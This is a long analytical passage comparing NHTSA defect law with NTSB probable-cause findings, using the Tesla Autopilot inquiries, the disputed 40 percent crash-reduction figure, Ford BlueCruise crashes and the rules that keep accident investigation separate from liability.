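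Comparison with other cars might have filled the gap, but in *X-Cars* it favoured GM. The two sides tested 302 X-cars and 528 comparable vehicles and found that X-cars were no more likely to lock their rear wheels first. No test reproduced the spins that drivers described.

NHTSA had itself contributed to the unusually high number of complaints. In January 1983 it gave television networks a film of an X-car spinning out of control, which an estimated 53 million people saw. It did not tell the networks that the test driver had braked on a slippery surface under instructions not to correct the skid. Of the complaints in the sample NHTSA analysed, 91 percent mentioned the bad publicity. GM recalled some of the cars in 1981 and more in 1983, after the broadcast. For the 611,651 cars with the brake set-ups that remained in use after both recalls, GM and NHTSA had received only 124 complaints of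 skidding before the broadcast, or about 20 per 100,000. That rate was comparable to those of other models NHTSA had investigated without finding a defect.

Starr kept the ruling narrow. If NHTSA has only circumstantial evidence, a judge may count the lack of an engineering explanation against it. The agency must also persuade the court that a defect in the vehicles is the more probable cause. But Starr did not rule out proving a defect through complaints, or require NHTSA to supply an engineering explanation.

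NHTSA's lawyers already knew that failures involving both driver and machine were hard to prove. Starr cited an earlier investigation of Ford transmissions that slipped from park into reverse. The agency had more than 23,000 reports but settled without a recall, partly because it was difficult to prove that a defect existed.

A crash with driver assistance on, like a skid and unlike a broken wheel, doesn't by itself show a defect, because any car can hit a truck if its driver isn't looking. To win a case on the crash record, NHTSA would need evidence that the system caused crashes that would not otherwise have happened. In January 2017 it had one well-documented death, and its own tests and survey had shown that Tesla's brakes were in line with the industry's. With *X-Cars* as precedent, a lawyer would not have wanted to take that evidence to trial.

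Losing one case can also lead a regulator to drop similar ones. In 1990 the GAO, Congress's audit office, reviewed 25 defect investigations that NHTSA had closed: 21 because the agency thought the safety risk too small to pursue, one because it had lost a federal appeal, and three because they resembled that case. If the lost appeal was *X-Cars*, as the date suggests, the ruling affected more than one model of car.

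### How probable cause differs

The NTSB can reach a finding from a single accident. In the Williston case it had to explain why Brown's Tesla hit the truck. It did not have to show that many other Tesla owners drove as he did, or that Teslas crashed more often than comparable cars.

The board's rules have it determine "one or more probable causes", as the National Agricultural Aviation Association's *NTSB Investigation Process* notes. Broadly, a condition belongs in the board's explanation if the accident would probably not have happened, or would have been less likely, without it. In the Williston case the board could name two drivers and a car's design without deciding how to divide the responsibility, but in a defect case a judge has to give a yes-or-no answer about one manufacturer's product.

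The board does not have to persuade a court. Its investigations are fact-finding proceedings with "no adverse parties" under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Nature of investigation*, and they are exempt from the statute that governs how most federal agencies make decisions. Chief Judge Edwards of the D.C. Circuit wrote that the board does not function as a "traditional regulatory or adjudicatory body".

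In *Joshi v. NTSB* (2015), the D.C. Circuit held that it could review neither the board's reports on a plane crash nor its refusal to reconsider them. The board had named a pilot, Georgina Joshi, as the most likely cause of the crash, and it refused her father's request to reconsider based on new evidence he had gathered. The court asked whether an agency's decision would "determine rights or obligations or give rise to legal consequences", and the board's reports do neither.

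If a manufacturer defies a NHTSA recall order, the government must sue and prove its case to a judge, who hears the evidence afresh. The NTSB can act on weaker evidence than NHTSA because its findings do not compel anyone to do anything. But a person or company that the board wrongly names has no comparable way to clear its name.

The NTSB can also look beyond the manufacturer and conclude that a crash happened partly because NHTSA had set no standard, a conclusion NHTSA cannot use to close a defect inquiry. In the Williston case, the board addressed four of its seven new recommendations to NHTSA and its parent department.

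### The same crashes under both tests

An example with invented numbers shows how the two tests can give different results. A manufacturer has sold 200,000 cars with a Level 2 system. In two years, eight of them have hit a crossing vehicle while the system was steering, or 4 per 100,000 cars. The table compares this rate with two possible rates for similar cars from other manufacturers. The calculations treat crashes as rare, independent events and use a Poisson distribution, the usual model for such counts.

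| | Peer rate of 5 per 100,000 | Peer rate of 1 per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes expected among 200,000 cars | 10 | 2 |
| Crashes observed | 8 | 8 |
| Chance of eight or more if the cars are no worse than their peers | 78% | 0.1% |
| Evidence of a defect from the crash record alone | Weak | Strong |
| What the NTSB could find about one of the crashes | The design contributed | The design contributed |

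Compared with the higher peer rate, the manufacturer's cars have done slightly better than average. NHTSA would struggle to persuade a judge that something was wrong with these cars in particular, and given *X-Cars*, it would probably lose. If the lower peer rate is used instead, chance is a poor explanation for eight crashes, and the agency has a case even if it cannot identify what is wrong with the software.

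Unreasonable risk would be easier to prove. If the cars stay on the road for another ten years and keep crashing at the same rate, there will be about 40 more crashes. After *Carburetors*, a manufacturer that had conceded a defect could hardly call that number negligible.

Suppose the NTSB investigates just one of the eight crashes and finds that the driver had been looking at a phone for 30 seconds and the car had given no warning. It can conclude that the design contributed, whatever the peer rate is. If other manufacturers' cars behave the same way, the board has a reason to write to those companies too. NHTSA's closure and the NTSB's finding would both be correct.

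The example also shows that comparing a car with its peers can miss a mistake that every manufacturer makes, because no car looks worse than the rest. NHTSA's survey of manufacturers in the Williston inquiry was good evidence that Tesla's brakes had not fallen behind the industry's, but it did not show that the industry's drivers were safe. Crashes per mile with the system on would be a better measure than crashes per car, since some owners use driver assistance every day and others hardly at all. If an engineer had traced the crashes to a specific software error, NHTSA would know the cause and could set the comparison aside.

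### How sure a regulator should be

NHTSA can mistakenly force a recall of cars that have no defect, or close an inquiry into cars that have one. How sure it should be before acting depends on how serious each mistake would be.

Let *p* be the probability that the cars have a safety-related defect, *C_fp* the cost of a wrong recall (a false positive) and *C_fn* the cost of a missed defect (a false negative). If the agency acts, its expected cost from error is (1 − *p*) × *C_fp*. If it does not, the expected cost is *p* × *C_fn*. Acting is better when the second figure is larger, which gives:

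*p* > *C_fp* / (*C_fp* + *C_fn*)

Suppose, again for illustration, that a workshop repair of the 200,000 cars would cost $300 each, or $60 million, and that leaving a real defect in place would cost $240 million in deaths, injuries and damage. The threshold is then 60 / (60 + 240), so the agency should act if it thinks the chance of a defect is more than 20 percent. If the manufacturer could instead send a software update at a total cost of $2 million, the threshold would fall to 2 / (2 + 240), or less than 1 percent.

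This formula comes from decision theory, and the statute does not require NHTSA to calculate anything like it. The closest case law is Leventhal's balance of safety against cost. The bulletin also fits the formula in one respect, because NHTSA gives less weight to a low frequency when the hazard is as serious as a fire. A more serious hazard makes a missed defect more harmful, which lowers the threshold.

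A mistaken recall can make cars less safe as well as waste money on repairs. The trial judge in *X-Cars* thought that any remedy for the rear wheels would make the front wheels lock sooner and lengthen the stopping distance. Similarly, a new warning in a driver-assistance system could annoy drivers so much that they switch the system off and lose whatever protection it gave them.

A court applies a different threshold. The government must prove a defect by a preponderance of the evidence, which means showing that the probability of a defect is above 50 percent. That threshold is right only if wrongly finding a defect and missing a real one are equally harmful. If NHTSA put the probability at 30 percent in the workshop example, it would have good reason to want a recall but would probably lose in court if the manufacturer refused. It could gather more evidence, press the company to act voluntarily,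 or close the case. Closing the case would not show that the cars have no defect, as NHTSA acknowledged when it closed the Tesla inquiry.

The NTSB can reasonably act at a lower probability than a regulator can. A mistaken recommendation usually does less harm than a mistaken recall, because the company or agency that receives a recommendation can examine the reasoning and decline to follow it. Two agencies with the same evidence, and the same uncertainty about what it means, may therefore act differently and both be right.

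### Foreseeable misuse was already covered

This account explains the findings on Tesla's brakes well. But the agencies disagreed about a driver who stopped paying attention, not about the brakes, and defect law already covered that case.

In 1975, Leventhal included foreseeable misuse in the definition of a defect, quoting a senator who wanted the statute to protect even a "lackadaisical" owner. NHTSA applied the principle to partial automation in the 2016 bulletin. It wrote that a semi-autonomous system may pose an unreasonable risk if it lets drivers give up control but does not adequately account for a distracted driver who must take over again. The agency published a draft on 1 April 2016, and the Center for Auto Safety sent a supporting comment on 2 May, five days before Brown died. The final version came out four months before NHTSA closed PE16-007.

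NHTSA cited both *Wheels* and the bulletin in the footnotes of its closing report, and it treated driver inattention as within its remit. It accepted Tesla's safeguards against inattention, while the NTSB found the same safeguards inadequate, so on this point the agencies disagreed about much the same question.

NHTSA made a judgement about the design when it accepted Tesla's safeguards. If it needed evidence fit for a trial, and one long distraction among many short ones was not enough, it could have written that it could not prove a defect. It also did not have to rely only on crash counts, since it had Tesla's own account of how the company had planned for misuse. It is less clear that a judge would have treated weak driver monitoring like a software error with a known cause. Tesla's warnings had worked as designed, unlike the arms and plugs in the GM cases, which had plainly failed.

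The legal definition of a defect was the same in 2023, when Tesla recalled Autopilot because its controls might not do enough to prevent misuse. The change must therefore have come from the evidence NHTSA had by then, or from how it judged that evidence.

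## The case that the regulator looked too narrowly and acted too late

At a public meeting on 25 February 2020, NTSB officials argued that NHTSA was waiting for problems with automated driving to appear when it could have acted to prevent them. The NTSB did not accept that NHTSA was simply doing a different job. If the officials were right, NHTSA examined Autopilot too narrowly in 2017 and then waited too long to examine it again.

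### The Mountain View crash

The meeting concerned the death of Walter Huang, an Apple engineer. On 23 March 2018, Huang was using Autopilot in his Tesla Model X on Highway 101 in Mountain View, California. The car steered left into the paved area between the traffic lanes and an exit ramp, accelerated to 71 mph and hit the end of a concrete barrier. AP reported that the car did not warn of a collision or brake, and that Huang did not brake or steer.

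The board unanimously found that Autopilot had steered the car out of its lane because of the system's limitations, according to Nation Thailand's *Deadly Tesla crash tied to technology and human failures, NTSB says* (2020). It found that Huang had not responded because he relied too much on Autopilot and was distracted, probably by a strategy game on his phone. The board named Tesla's "ineffective monitoring of driver engagement" as a contributing factor. Tesla was still judging attention by the torque on the steering wheel, a method the board had criticised after the Williston crash.

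Huang knew about the fault. He had told relatives that the car swerved at that spot, and a few days before his death he had corrected it there himself. Tesla cited this knowledge when it blamed him for the crash. But the crash also suggests that knowing about a weakness is not enough to keep a driver watching for it. According to KQED, Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, was unimpressed by the defence that Tesla had warned people. Tesla had described Autopilot as a "beta" product, meaning one whose bugs it was still finding, and Landsberg said it was "pretty foreseeable" that somebody would have trouble with a system that had known bugs.

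Robert Molloy, the NTSB's director of highway safety, called NHTSA's hands-off approach to these systems "misguided". NHTSA had many open investigations of Tesla crashes, but the NTSB thought it was essentially "waiting for problems to occur". Robert Sumwalt, the NTSB's chairman, complained about a lack of safeguards against "foreseeable misuses of technology". The board recommended that NHTSA evaluate whether Tesla's systems "pose an unreasonable risk to safety" and, if they did, use its enforcement powers.

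Those words come from the vehicle-safety statute, so the board was asking NHTSA to apply its own legal standard. The recommendation implies that NHTSA had not yet done this properly. That is a little unfair, because NHTSA had considered misuse in the Williston inquiry, although it had not published any test of Tesla's safeguards.

NHTSA replied that it had investigations open into 14 Tesla crashes and would use its defect powers if needed. It added that every vehicle on sale required a human driver to stay in control at all times, and that it had long advised developers to use "appropriate driver-vehicle interaction strategies". The 14 investigations show that the agency was not ignoring the crashes, but each covered a single crash, and NHTSA opened no new defect investigation of Autopilot until 2021, according to AgriNews (2023). Its statement that drivers had to stay in control also did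 not address the NTSB's point that many would fail to do so.

Part of this dispute is about which power NHTSA should use. A defect inquiry examines products already on the road, so it usually starts after something has gone wrong, while a safety standard applies before a product goes on sale. NHTSA can write standards, and the NTSB wanted it to do so for partial automation. But NHTSA's own 2016 bulletin had made clear that even a defect inquiry does not have to wait for a long list of crashes.

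### The 40 percent figure

After Huang's death, Tesla said the US government had found that Autopilot reduced crash rates by as much as 40 percent. The figure came from NHTSA's closing report on the Williston inquiry, which compared airbag deployments per mile before and after Tesla installed Autosteer. NHTSA's spreadsheet had 86 deployments in 64.8 million miles before installation and 192 in 235.9 million miles afterwards. That gives rates of 1.33 and 0.81 per million miles, a fall of 39 percent.

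NHTSA noted in footnotes that only about a third of the cars had covered any distance before Tesla installed the software, and that the crash rates included all driving, whether or not Autopilot was on. The comparison therefore could not show that Autopilot prevented crashes while it was steering. In May 2018, according to Insurance Journal, NHTSA called it a "cursory comparison" that "did not assess the effectiveness of this technology". The agency said it had wanted to check whether cars with Autosteer crashed more, because that "could have indicated that further investigation was necessary".

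Outsiders could not check the arithmetic until a research company in Maryland sued for the data. According to Quality Control Systems Corp.'s *NHTSA's Implausible Safety Claim for Tesla's Autosteer Driver Assistance System* (2019), NHTSA had refused to release the data because it thought disclosure would cause Tesla "substantial competitive harm". The government released it in November 2018, 677 days after NHTSA published the figure.

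The data had large gaps. NHTSA had no mileage reading from before Autosteer was installed for 14,260 cars, about a third of the total. It counted these cars' 15 earlier airbag deployments but none of their earlier miles. For another 8,881 cars, NHTSA left out every mile between the last reading before installation and the first one after it. The missing distance was 2.6 times the "before" mileage that NHTSA counted for those cars. Leaving out miles makes the crash rate look too high, and here it mostly inflated the rate before Autosteer.

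The table shows how much the results depend on the missing miles. The first two rows use the company's figures. The last two show the two most extreme ways to allocate the missing miles for the 8,881 cars.

| Cars | Deployments per million miles before Autosteer | After Autosteer | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 43,781, as NHTSA counted them | 1.33 | 0.81 | −39% |
| 5,714 with complete mileage | 0.76 | 1.21 | +59% |
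| 8,881 with a gap, if all the missing miles came before installation | 0.44 | 0.71 | +61% |
| 8,881 with a gap, if all the missing miles came after installation | 1.59 | 0.37 | −77% |

The 59 percent increase is not a reliable measure of Autosteer's effect either. It is based on 32 airbag deployments before installation and 64 after, and a 95 percent confidence interval calculated from those counts runs from an increase of about 4 percent to one of about 140 percent. Survival bias also makes the earlier rate look too low, because the comparison left out cars that were written off before Tesla could install Autosteer but included cars wrecked afterwards. Quality Control Systems Corp. acknowledged this problem and said it could not judge whether the data were trustworthy. It also found that cars with more miles had fewer airbag crashes, the opposite of what would be expected.

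Nobody knows whether Autosteer raised or lowered the crash rate of these cars. NHTSA itself described the comparison as a screening test for deciding whether to look further. Done correctly, the comparison would have given no clear answer, and its only complete data pointed to an increase in the crash rate. NHTSA had other reasons for closing the Williston inquiry, but the comparison should not have reassured it.

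### The second Autopilot inquiry

NHTSA returned to Autopilot in 2021, after several Teslas hit emergency vehicles at the scenes of earlier incidents. On 8 June 2022 it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA22002. NHTSA now suspected that Autopilot's controls might be "insufficient to prevent crashes due to lack of driver engagement", according to its *EA22002 Close Resume* (2024).

Investigators reviewed 956 crashes initially alleged to involve Autopilot use. They assessed 446 of them, dating from 2018 to August 2022, using the cars' video, event data recorders and logs. They assessed the other 510, from the following year, mainly from Tesla's written accounts, with video and logs for some. Tesla had filed those accounts under NHTSA's 2021 standing order, which requires manufacturers to report crashes involving driver assistance.

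They set aside 489 crashes, mostly because the data were inadequate, another vehicle was at fault or Autopilot was not in use. This group also included 75 crashes involving the test version of Full Self-Driving. The other 467 fell into three categories:

- In 211 crashes, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path. These killed 14 people in 13 fatal crashes and injured at least 49.
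- In 145, the car lost grip on a wet or otherwise slippery road.
- In 111, the driver seemed to have switched off Autosteer by accident, by turning the wheel, while the cruise control stayed on. In the cases that investigators studied closely, most of the cars crashed within five seconds.

The frontal collisions gave the clearest evidence about attention. For 109 of them, investigators could measure how long the hazard would have been visible to an attentive driver. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) gives these results:

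| Time the hazard was visible before impact | Crashes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 | 17% |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 | 37% |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 | 39% |
| Less than 2 seconds | 8 | 7% |

In 59 of the 109 crashes, the driver had at least five seconds to react. Investigators also examined drivers' reactions in 135 incidents and found that in 82 percent of them, the driver either did not brake or braked less than a second before impact.

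In 2017 NHTSA had called a seven-second distraction uncommon, based on the crashes it had reviewed. That sample covered airbag crashes of many kinds, while the later timing figures cover only frontal collisions with good data, so the two are not directly comparable. Still, the kind of crash that NHTSA had treated as an exception in 2017 was now the main part of its case. The drivers had also met Tesla's requirements for showing that they were engaged, so a driver could satisfy the monitoring without watching the road.

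These figures do not show how often people using Autopilot stop paying attention, because drivers who looked up in time avoided the crash and are missing from the sample. NHTSA also could not say how often cars crashed with Autopilot on. Tesla learned mainly of crashes severe enough to set off an airbag or another explosive safety device, and only if the car still had a mobile connection and a working antenna. Nationally, airbags deploy in only 18 percent of the crashes that police report. Most other manufacturers had even less data because they relied on customers to report crashes. A simple comparison of crash counts would have made Tesla look worse partly because it knew about more of its crashes.

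NHTSA therefore compared Tesla's design with those of other manufacturers, sending them questions and testing their cars. It concluded that Tesla was an "industry outlier" because it combined weak driver monitoring with a system that would do a lot of the driving in many places. Autopilot also resisted when drivers tried to adjust the steering, then switched Autosteer off if they persisted. NHTSA thought this could discourage drivers from taking part in the driving. The other systems it tested let the driver steer and then resumed by themselves. NHTSA also criticised the name "Autopilot", which it had left out of the Williston inquiry, and noted that competitors used more modest words such as "assist".

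The design comparison gave NHTSA an explanation based on the cars themselves, which it had lacked in *X-Cars*. Autopilot encouraged drivers to trust it and did too little to check that they were watching the road, and the crash data fitted that explanation. But NHTSA published neither scores nor crash rates for the other manufacturers, so outsiders cannot tell how much Tesla differed from them. No judge has ruled on the argument, because Tesla agreed to a recall.

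### The recall and its remedy

NHTSA discussed its findings with Tesla several times in late 2023. On 12 December, Tesla filed recall 23V838, which covered 2,031,220 vehicles, including every model it had produced with any version of Autopilot. Electrek (2024) reports that Tesla disagreed with NHTSA's findings but agreed to add more warnings. In its filing, Tesla conceded only that the controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse".

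The remedy was a remote software update. According to the recall report, which Teslarati quoted, the update made visual alerts more prominent and Autosteer simpler to switch on and off. It added checks on drivers who used Autosteer away from controlled-access highways or near traffic controls, and it suspended Autosteer use for those who repeatedly failed to pay attention. This fell short of the limits the NTSB had wanted after Williston, because Tesla owners could still use Autosteer on other roads.

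NHTSA closed EA22002 on 25 April 2024 and opened a recall query, RQ24009, the same day. NHTSA's *RQ24009 Open Resume* (2024) lists 20 crashes of updated cars, none with a reported injury. It also notes that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. Tesla had sent out further updates that seemed to address the same safety concerns without making them part of the recall, and NHTSA wanted to know why.

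The agency had also begun testing updated cars. With the camera covered, it found no difference between the old and new software in when the warnings began, according to a letter quoted in PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024). This was one test under one condition, but the timing of warnings was central to the case.

By January 2026, Tesla had updated 2,007,492 of the recalled cars, or almost 99 percent, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). That figure does not measure whether the update made drivers more attentive. NHTSA opened the recall query more than two and a half years ago and does not appear to have published a result, although its target for such queries is eight months.

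### Why the conclusion changed

The law was the same in both inquiries, but much else was different.

| | PE16-007, closed January 2017 | EA22002, closed April 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Cars covered | 43,781 | 2,031,220 |
| Suspected defect | Emergency braking or Autopilot may not work as designed | Autopilot's controls may not keep drivers engaged |
| Fatal crashes in the main evidence | 1 | 13 |
| Main comparison with other manufacturers | Emergency braking | Driver monitoring, steering, permitted conditions, ease of use, names |
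| The name "Autopilot" | Outside the scope | May lead drivers to trust the system too much |
| Outcome | No defect trend identified | Recall |

Thirteen fatal crashes are far better evidence of a pattern than one, and NHTSA would have found them much easier to defend in court. But the second inquiry also covered 46 times as many cars. The first had one fatal crash for 43,781 cars, and the second had one for about every 156,000, over a longer period. This suggests that NHTSA had more crashes to study mainly because Tesla had sold more cars, which NHTSA's critics would say is the result of waiting for problems. The figures do not show that Autopilot had become safer, because a rate based on a single death is unreliable and Tesla did not know about every crash.

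NHTSA also had better data by 2023, including video from the cars and regular crash reports from manufacturers. It began requiring those reports with its 2021 order, four years after the NTSB had asked for them.

The effect of a change of leadership is harder to assess. NHTSA closed the Williston inquiry on the last full day of the Obama administration and obtained the recall under Joe Biden, so both decisions came from Democratic administrations, though not from the same officials. The NTSB made its Mountain View criticism between the two, during Donald Trump's first term. New leaders may have cared more about driver attention, but NHTSA's published findings don't show how much difference that made.

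The wider question explains much of the change. Misuse was a side issue in the Williston inquiry but the subject of EA22002. NHTSA did not need 13 fatal crashes to compare Autopilot's driver monitoring with other systems or to consider whether its name misled people. It could have done both during the Williston inquiry.

The change is clearest in a July 2023 crash near Warrenton, Virginia. A 2023 Tesla Model Y was travelling at highway speed on a rural road when it hit the side of a tractor-trailer turning across its path. The road had cross traffic, as US-27A did in Williston. NHTSA inspected the car and the scene and concluded that an attentive driver would have seen the truck in time to avoid it. It had reached the same conclusion about Joshua Brown's crash. NHTSA did not publish how many seconds the driver had to react or when the driver's hands were on the wheel, so the two crashes cannot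 be compared in detail.

In 2017, NHTSA treated the Williston crash, in which a car hit a truck crossing the road, mainly as showing a limit on what emergency braking could do. In 2024, it used a nearly identical crash at Warrenton as an example of Autopilot failing to keep a driver engaged. If the agency had still been asking whether the car braked as well as its competitors, Warrenton might have counted in Tesla's favour or not counted at all. Taking the 2024 approach to Williston would have given the agency the same kind of evidence against Autopilot's design years earlier, though from only one crash.

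NHTSA would have struggled to win in court on a single crash, so the NTSB's criticism is stronger if it is about what NHTSA did next. Without proof of a defect, the agency could still have kept the inquiry open, compared monitoring systems or required regular crash reports. All 13 fatal crashes in EA22002 happened after NHTSA closed the first case.

An earlier recall might not have prevented those deaths. If NHTSA had obtained the 2023 remedy in 2017, it might have had the same doubts about whether the remedy worked. There is also reason to doubt any remedy that consists mainly of warnings. In *Opening Remarks on the Fatal Crashes*, Homendy cited a 2024 study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in which drivers learned the sequence of a system's safeguards and found opportunities to do other things. Brown had apparently done much the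 same in 2016. Acting earlier would have given NHTSA more time to discover which safeguards work, though the first ones might not have worked.

### Ford BlueCruise

NHTSA moved faster with Ford's BlueCruise. It opened a preliminary evaluation on 25 April 2024, about two months after the first of two fatal crashes. It had also alerted the NTSB to that first crash. In both crashes, a Mustang Mach-E travelling at more than 70 mph at night with BlueCruise on hit a stationary vehicle, and neither the driver nor the system braked or steered. The San Antonio crash killed one person and the Philadelphia crash killed two.

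The NTSB concluded in March 2026 that overreliance on the automation contributed to both crashes. According to KVIA, a navigation system had probably distracted the San Antonio driver. The Philadelphia driver was impaired by alcohol and was going about 27 mph over the limit in a work zone. In that case the board also blamed Ford for failing to combine its speed controls properly with BlueCruise, as quoted in *Ford BlueCruise Safety Issues 'Contributed' to Fatal Crashes*. Drivers could set the cruise control as much as 20 mph above the speed limit.

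BlueCruise already had versions of the two safeguards the NTSB had wanted after Williston. It works hands-free only on roads Ford has selected, and it uses a camera to check where the driver is looking. The NTSB found the camera monitoring ineffective. It missed glances away from the road, and it could not tell whether a driver was looking at the road or at a phone held in front of it. The two crashes therefore suggest that NHTSA would not have solved the problem by adopting the NTSB's advice in 2017. They also support the NTSB's request for performance standards, since BlueCruise would have met a rule that merely required a camera.

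NHTSA's inquiry examines some of the same issues. NHTSA's *EA25001 Open Resume* (2025) records that the agency upgraded the case to an engineering analysis on 17 January 2025, covering 129,222 Mach-Es. The agency had found that Ford designed the cruise control to ignore stationary objects at 62 mph or more, because the sensors might react to things that are not there. It knew of four BlueCruise crashes and had a larger set of complaints from Ford owners whose cruise control had unexpectedly failed to slow for a stopped or slow vehicle. The charge of looking too narrowly is weaker here than in the Williston inquiry, where NHTSA examined the system's limitation much more closely than it examined the driver, because this time it planned to study both the limitation and "drivers' ability to respond" when the system cannot handle a situation.

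Ford responded to the NTSB by noting that the board had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise". That does not settle NHTSA's question, because a cruise control designed not to respond to stopped cars when travelling at 70 mph has no equipment failure when it doesn't respond to one. Ford also argues, more persuasively, that drivers remain responsible for their speed and that versions 1.4 and later of BlueCruise work only with automatic emergency braking switched on, according to ArcaMax. A court might also treat drunk driving far above the speed limit as gross abuse. The San Antonio crash would be stronger evidence of a defect, because distraction is much easier to foresee.

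At the March meeting, board member Thomas Chapman accused NHTSA of a "lack of leadership" on driver assistance (Shepardson, 2026). The NTSB had used the same words about federal regulators in 2020. NHTSA still often waits for crashes before investigating. In September 2026 it opened an inquiry into openpilot, comma.ai's driver-assistance software, after five crashes into stopped vehicles had killed three people, according to *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3* (Lambert, 2026). But it does not always wait for deaths. In October 2025 it opened an investigation of 2.9 million Teslas after more than 50 reports that Full Self-Driving had broken traffic laws, according to *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (Insurance Journal, 2026).

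The BlueCruise inquiry was still open when the NTSB published its findings, and it appears not to have closed or led to a recall since. NHTSA's 18-month target for the engineering analysis passed in July 2026. Meanwhile, Dnistran reports in *Ford's BlueCruise Driving Assist System Hits 1 Billion Hands-Free Miles* that Ford put more than half a million vehicles with BlueCruise on the road in 2025. Ford has since extended hands-free driving to pickup trucks that are towing.

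## The case for keeping investigation apart from blame

The NTSB could criticise Tesla, Ford and NHTSA freely because its findings carried no penalty. Many people in aviation safety think investigations work best this way. They argue that people tell investigators more when nobody can use their words against them, and that investigators who do not need a culprit can keep asking why an accident happened until they reach a company's management or the rules it worked under.

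Counts of incident reports are a rough test of the claim about disclosure. The best example in automated driving for the claim about causes is the 2018 death of a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, which both investigators and prosecutors examined.

### Where the argument came from

American officials first used the argument to keep crash investigations secret. The Commerce Department began investigating plane crashes in 1926 and published a few full reports, but stopped publishing them when the industry objected, according to Rosa's *Federal Accident Investigations* (2018). Officials said they could not compel witnesses to talk, and that pilots would keep quiet if what they said could become public or cost them their jobs. They also worried that lawsuits for damages would put airlines out of business. When lawyers asked in 1930 how to find eyewitnesses to a crash, the head of the department's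 legal section suggested asking airport officials and people who lived nearby.

A 1931 crash that killed the famous football coach Knute Rockne made this secrecy hard to defend. Investigators issued conflicting explanations and retracted them. They then found a mechanical defect in every aircraft of the same type, but did not tell the public why those aircraft had stopped carrying passengers. In 1934 Congress required a public report on the probable cause of every fatal crash and gave investigators the power to subpoena witnesses. As a compromise, Congress barred the use of the reports in court.

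American investigators have had the power to compel evidence for as long as the bar has existed. A subpoena can produce a maintenance log, but it is less likely to make a pilot admit confusion or an engineer explain why a design had seemed safe enough. The argument about disclosure is strongest for such admissions and explanations.

In 1951 the Civil Aeronautics Board, which then investigated crashes, gave a court five reasons why its staff should not testify in damages suits. *Admissibility of National Transportation Safety Board Reports in Civil Air Crash Litigation* (Atwood, 1987) lists them. Only one was that confidentiality encouraged frank disclosure. The others were that the board's job was to prevent accidents, that an investigator might disagree with its final conclusion, that testimony would influence who paid damages, and that its experts would spend their time in court.

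Modern supporters put more weight on disclosure. FlightGlobal, an aviation news outlet, describes an air traffic controller who makes an honest mistake and does not dare to report it, so nobody learns of the risk. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, says in its guidance on the use of safety information that the only purpose of protecting this information is to keep it available. By that reasoning, protecting the people who supply information is justified only as far as it helps investigators obtain it.

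### What the rules protect

The main international rules are in Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation. As *ICAO provisions on the protection of accident/incident investigation records* (Desjardin, 2020) explains, the sole objective of an investigation is to prevent accidents, and countries must keep it separate from any proceedings to apportion blame or liability. They must also withhold certain records from other uses, including cockpit recordings, witness statements, medical information, investigators' opinions and draft reports.

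Each country designates an authority that can release protected records if it decides that the benefit outweighs the likely harm to the current investigation and future ones. ICAO calls this a balancing test. Many countries have not fully implemented the rules. In October 2020, the worldwide implementation score in ICAO's audits was 42 percent for keeping accident and judicial investigations separate while ensuring that they cooperate.

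*Regulation (EU) No 996/2010* (2010) makes these principles binding law for aviation in the European Union. Reports must protect the anonymity of the people involved, and a safety recommendation must not create a presumption of blame. The regulation defines causes as the events and conditions that led to an accident, and states that identifying them does not imply fault.

European prosecutors can still investigate the same crash, and much of the regulation deals with how the two inquiries share evidence. The safety investigator keeps custody of the flight recorders. If a test might destroy evidence, the investigator must first ask the judicial authorities to agree, but can go ahead if they have not done so within two weeks. If the judicial authorities seize evidence, the investigator must have immediate and unlimited access to it. Investigators must also give aviation regulators the relevant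 facts, which the regulators can act on, but not witness statements or other specially protected records.

Neither Annex 13 nor the EU regulation covers car crashes, but the American bar on using NTSB reports does, because it applies to every kind of accident the board investigates. Under section 1154(b) of Title 49 of the U.S. Code, in *Discovery and use of cockpit and surface vehicle recordings and transcripts*, no part of a board report may be admitted into evidence or "used in a civil action for damages" arising from a matter in the report. The wording does not mention criminal trials or enforcement by a regulator such as NHTSA.

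### What litigants can still use

Read literally, section 1154(b) would keep every page of an NTSB report out of a damages suit. The courts have never applied it that broadly, because investigators are sometimes the only people who have seen the evidence. In the 1951 case, a federal appeals court kept the report out but held that a judge could make the investigator testify, partly because the investigator might have been the only person allowed to examine the wreckage. Eight months later, another appeals court admitted an investigator's report because it recorded observations of the wreckage and gave no opinion on the cause.

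By the end of the 1960s, courts had settled on excluding only the agency's views on probable cause. The NTSB's regulations now similarly bar litigants from using a "Board accident report," which contains the board's conclusions, but let them use a "factual accident report," which contains the results of an investigator's work.

| Material | Can a litigant use it in a US damages suit? |
|---|---|
| The board's report and probable cause | No, but it sometimes gets in because nobody objects |
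| An investigator's factual report | Usually |
| An investigator's testimony | Yes, on the facts |
| Raw data, such as radar tracks | Usually |
| Investigators' drafts and internal analysis | Usually not |
| Cockpit or vehicle voice and video recordings | Only if a judge reviews them privately and finds that a fair trial requires them |

Judges strictly enforce the separation between investigation and blame when asked. In *Wells et al v. Robinson Helicopter Co., Inc* (Southern District of Mississippi, 2015), the manufacturer attached the board's report to its filings, saying it was only for background. The judge struck it and suggested that lawyers should not mention such reports in filings. Rosa describes a Georgia case, *Knous v. United States*, in which the plaintiffs offered to rewrite their complaint so that it no longer said who had determined the cause. The judge replied that the passive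 voice "may obscure who made the determination" but did not change the allegation's source.

The *Knous* case also shows why courts want to reach their own conclusions. The NTSB had found that an air traffic controller contributed to a fatal plane crash by not telling the pilot about precipitation. After a trial, the court ruled that the controller had acted reasonably by passing on three other pilots' weather reports. Both conclusions can be right, because a reasonable decision can still contribute to an accident. If the NTSB's finding had counted as evidence of negligence, the government might have had to pay damages for a reasonable decision.

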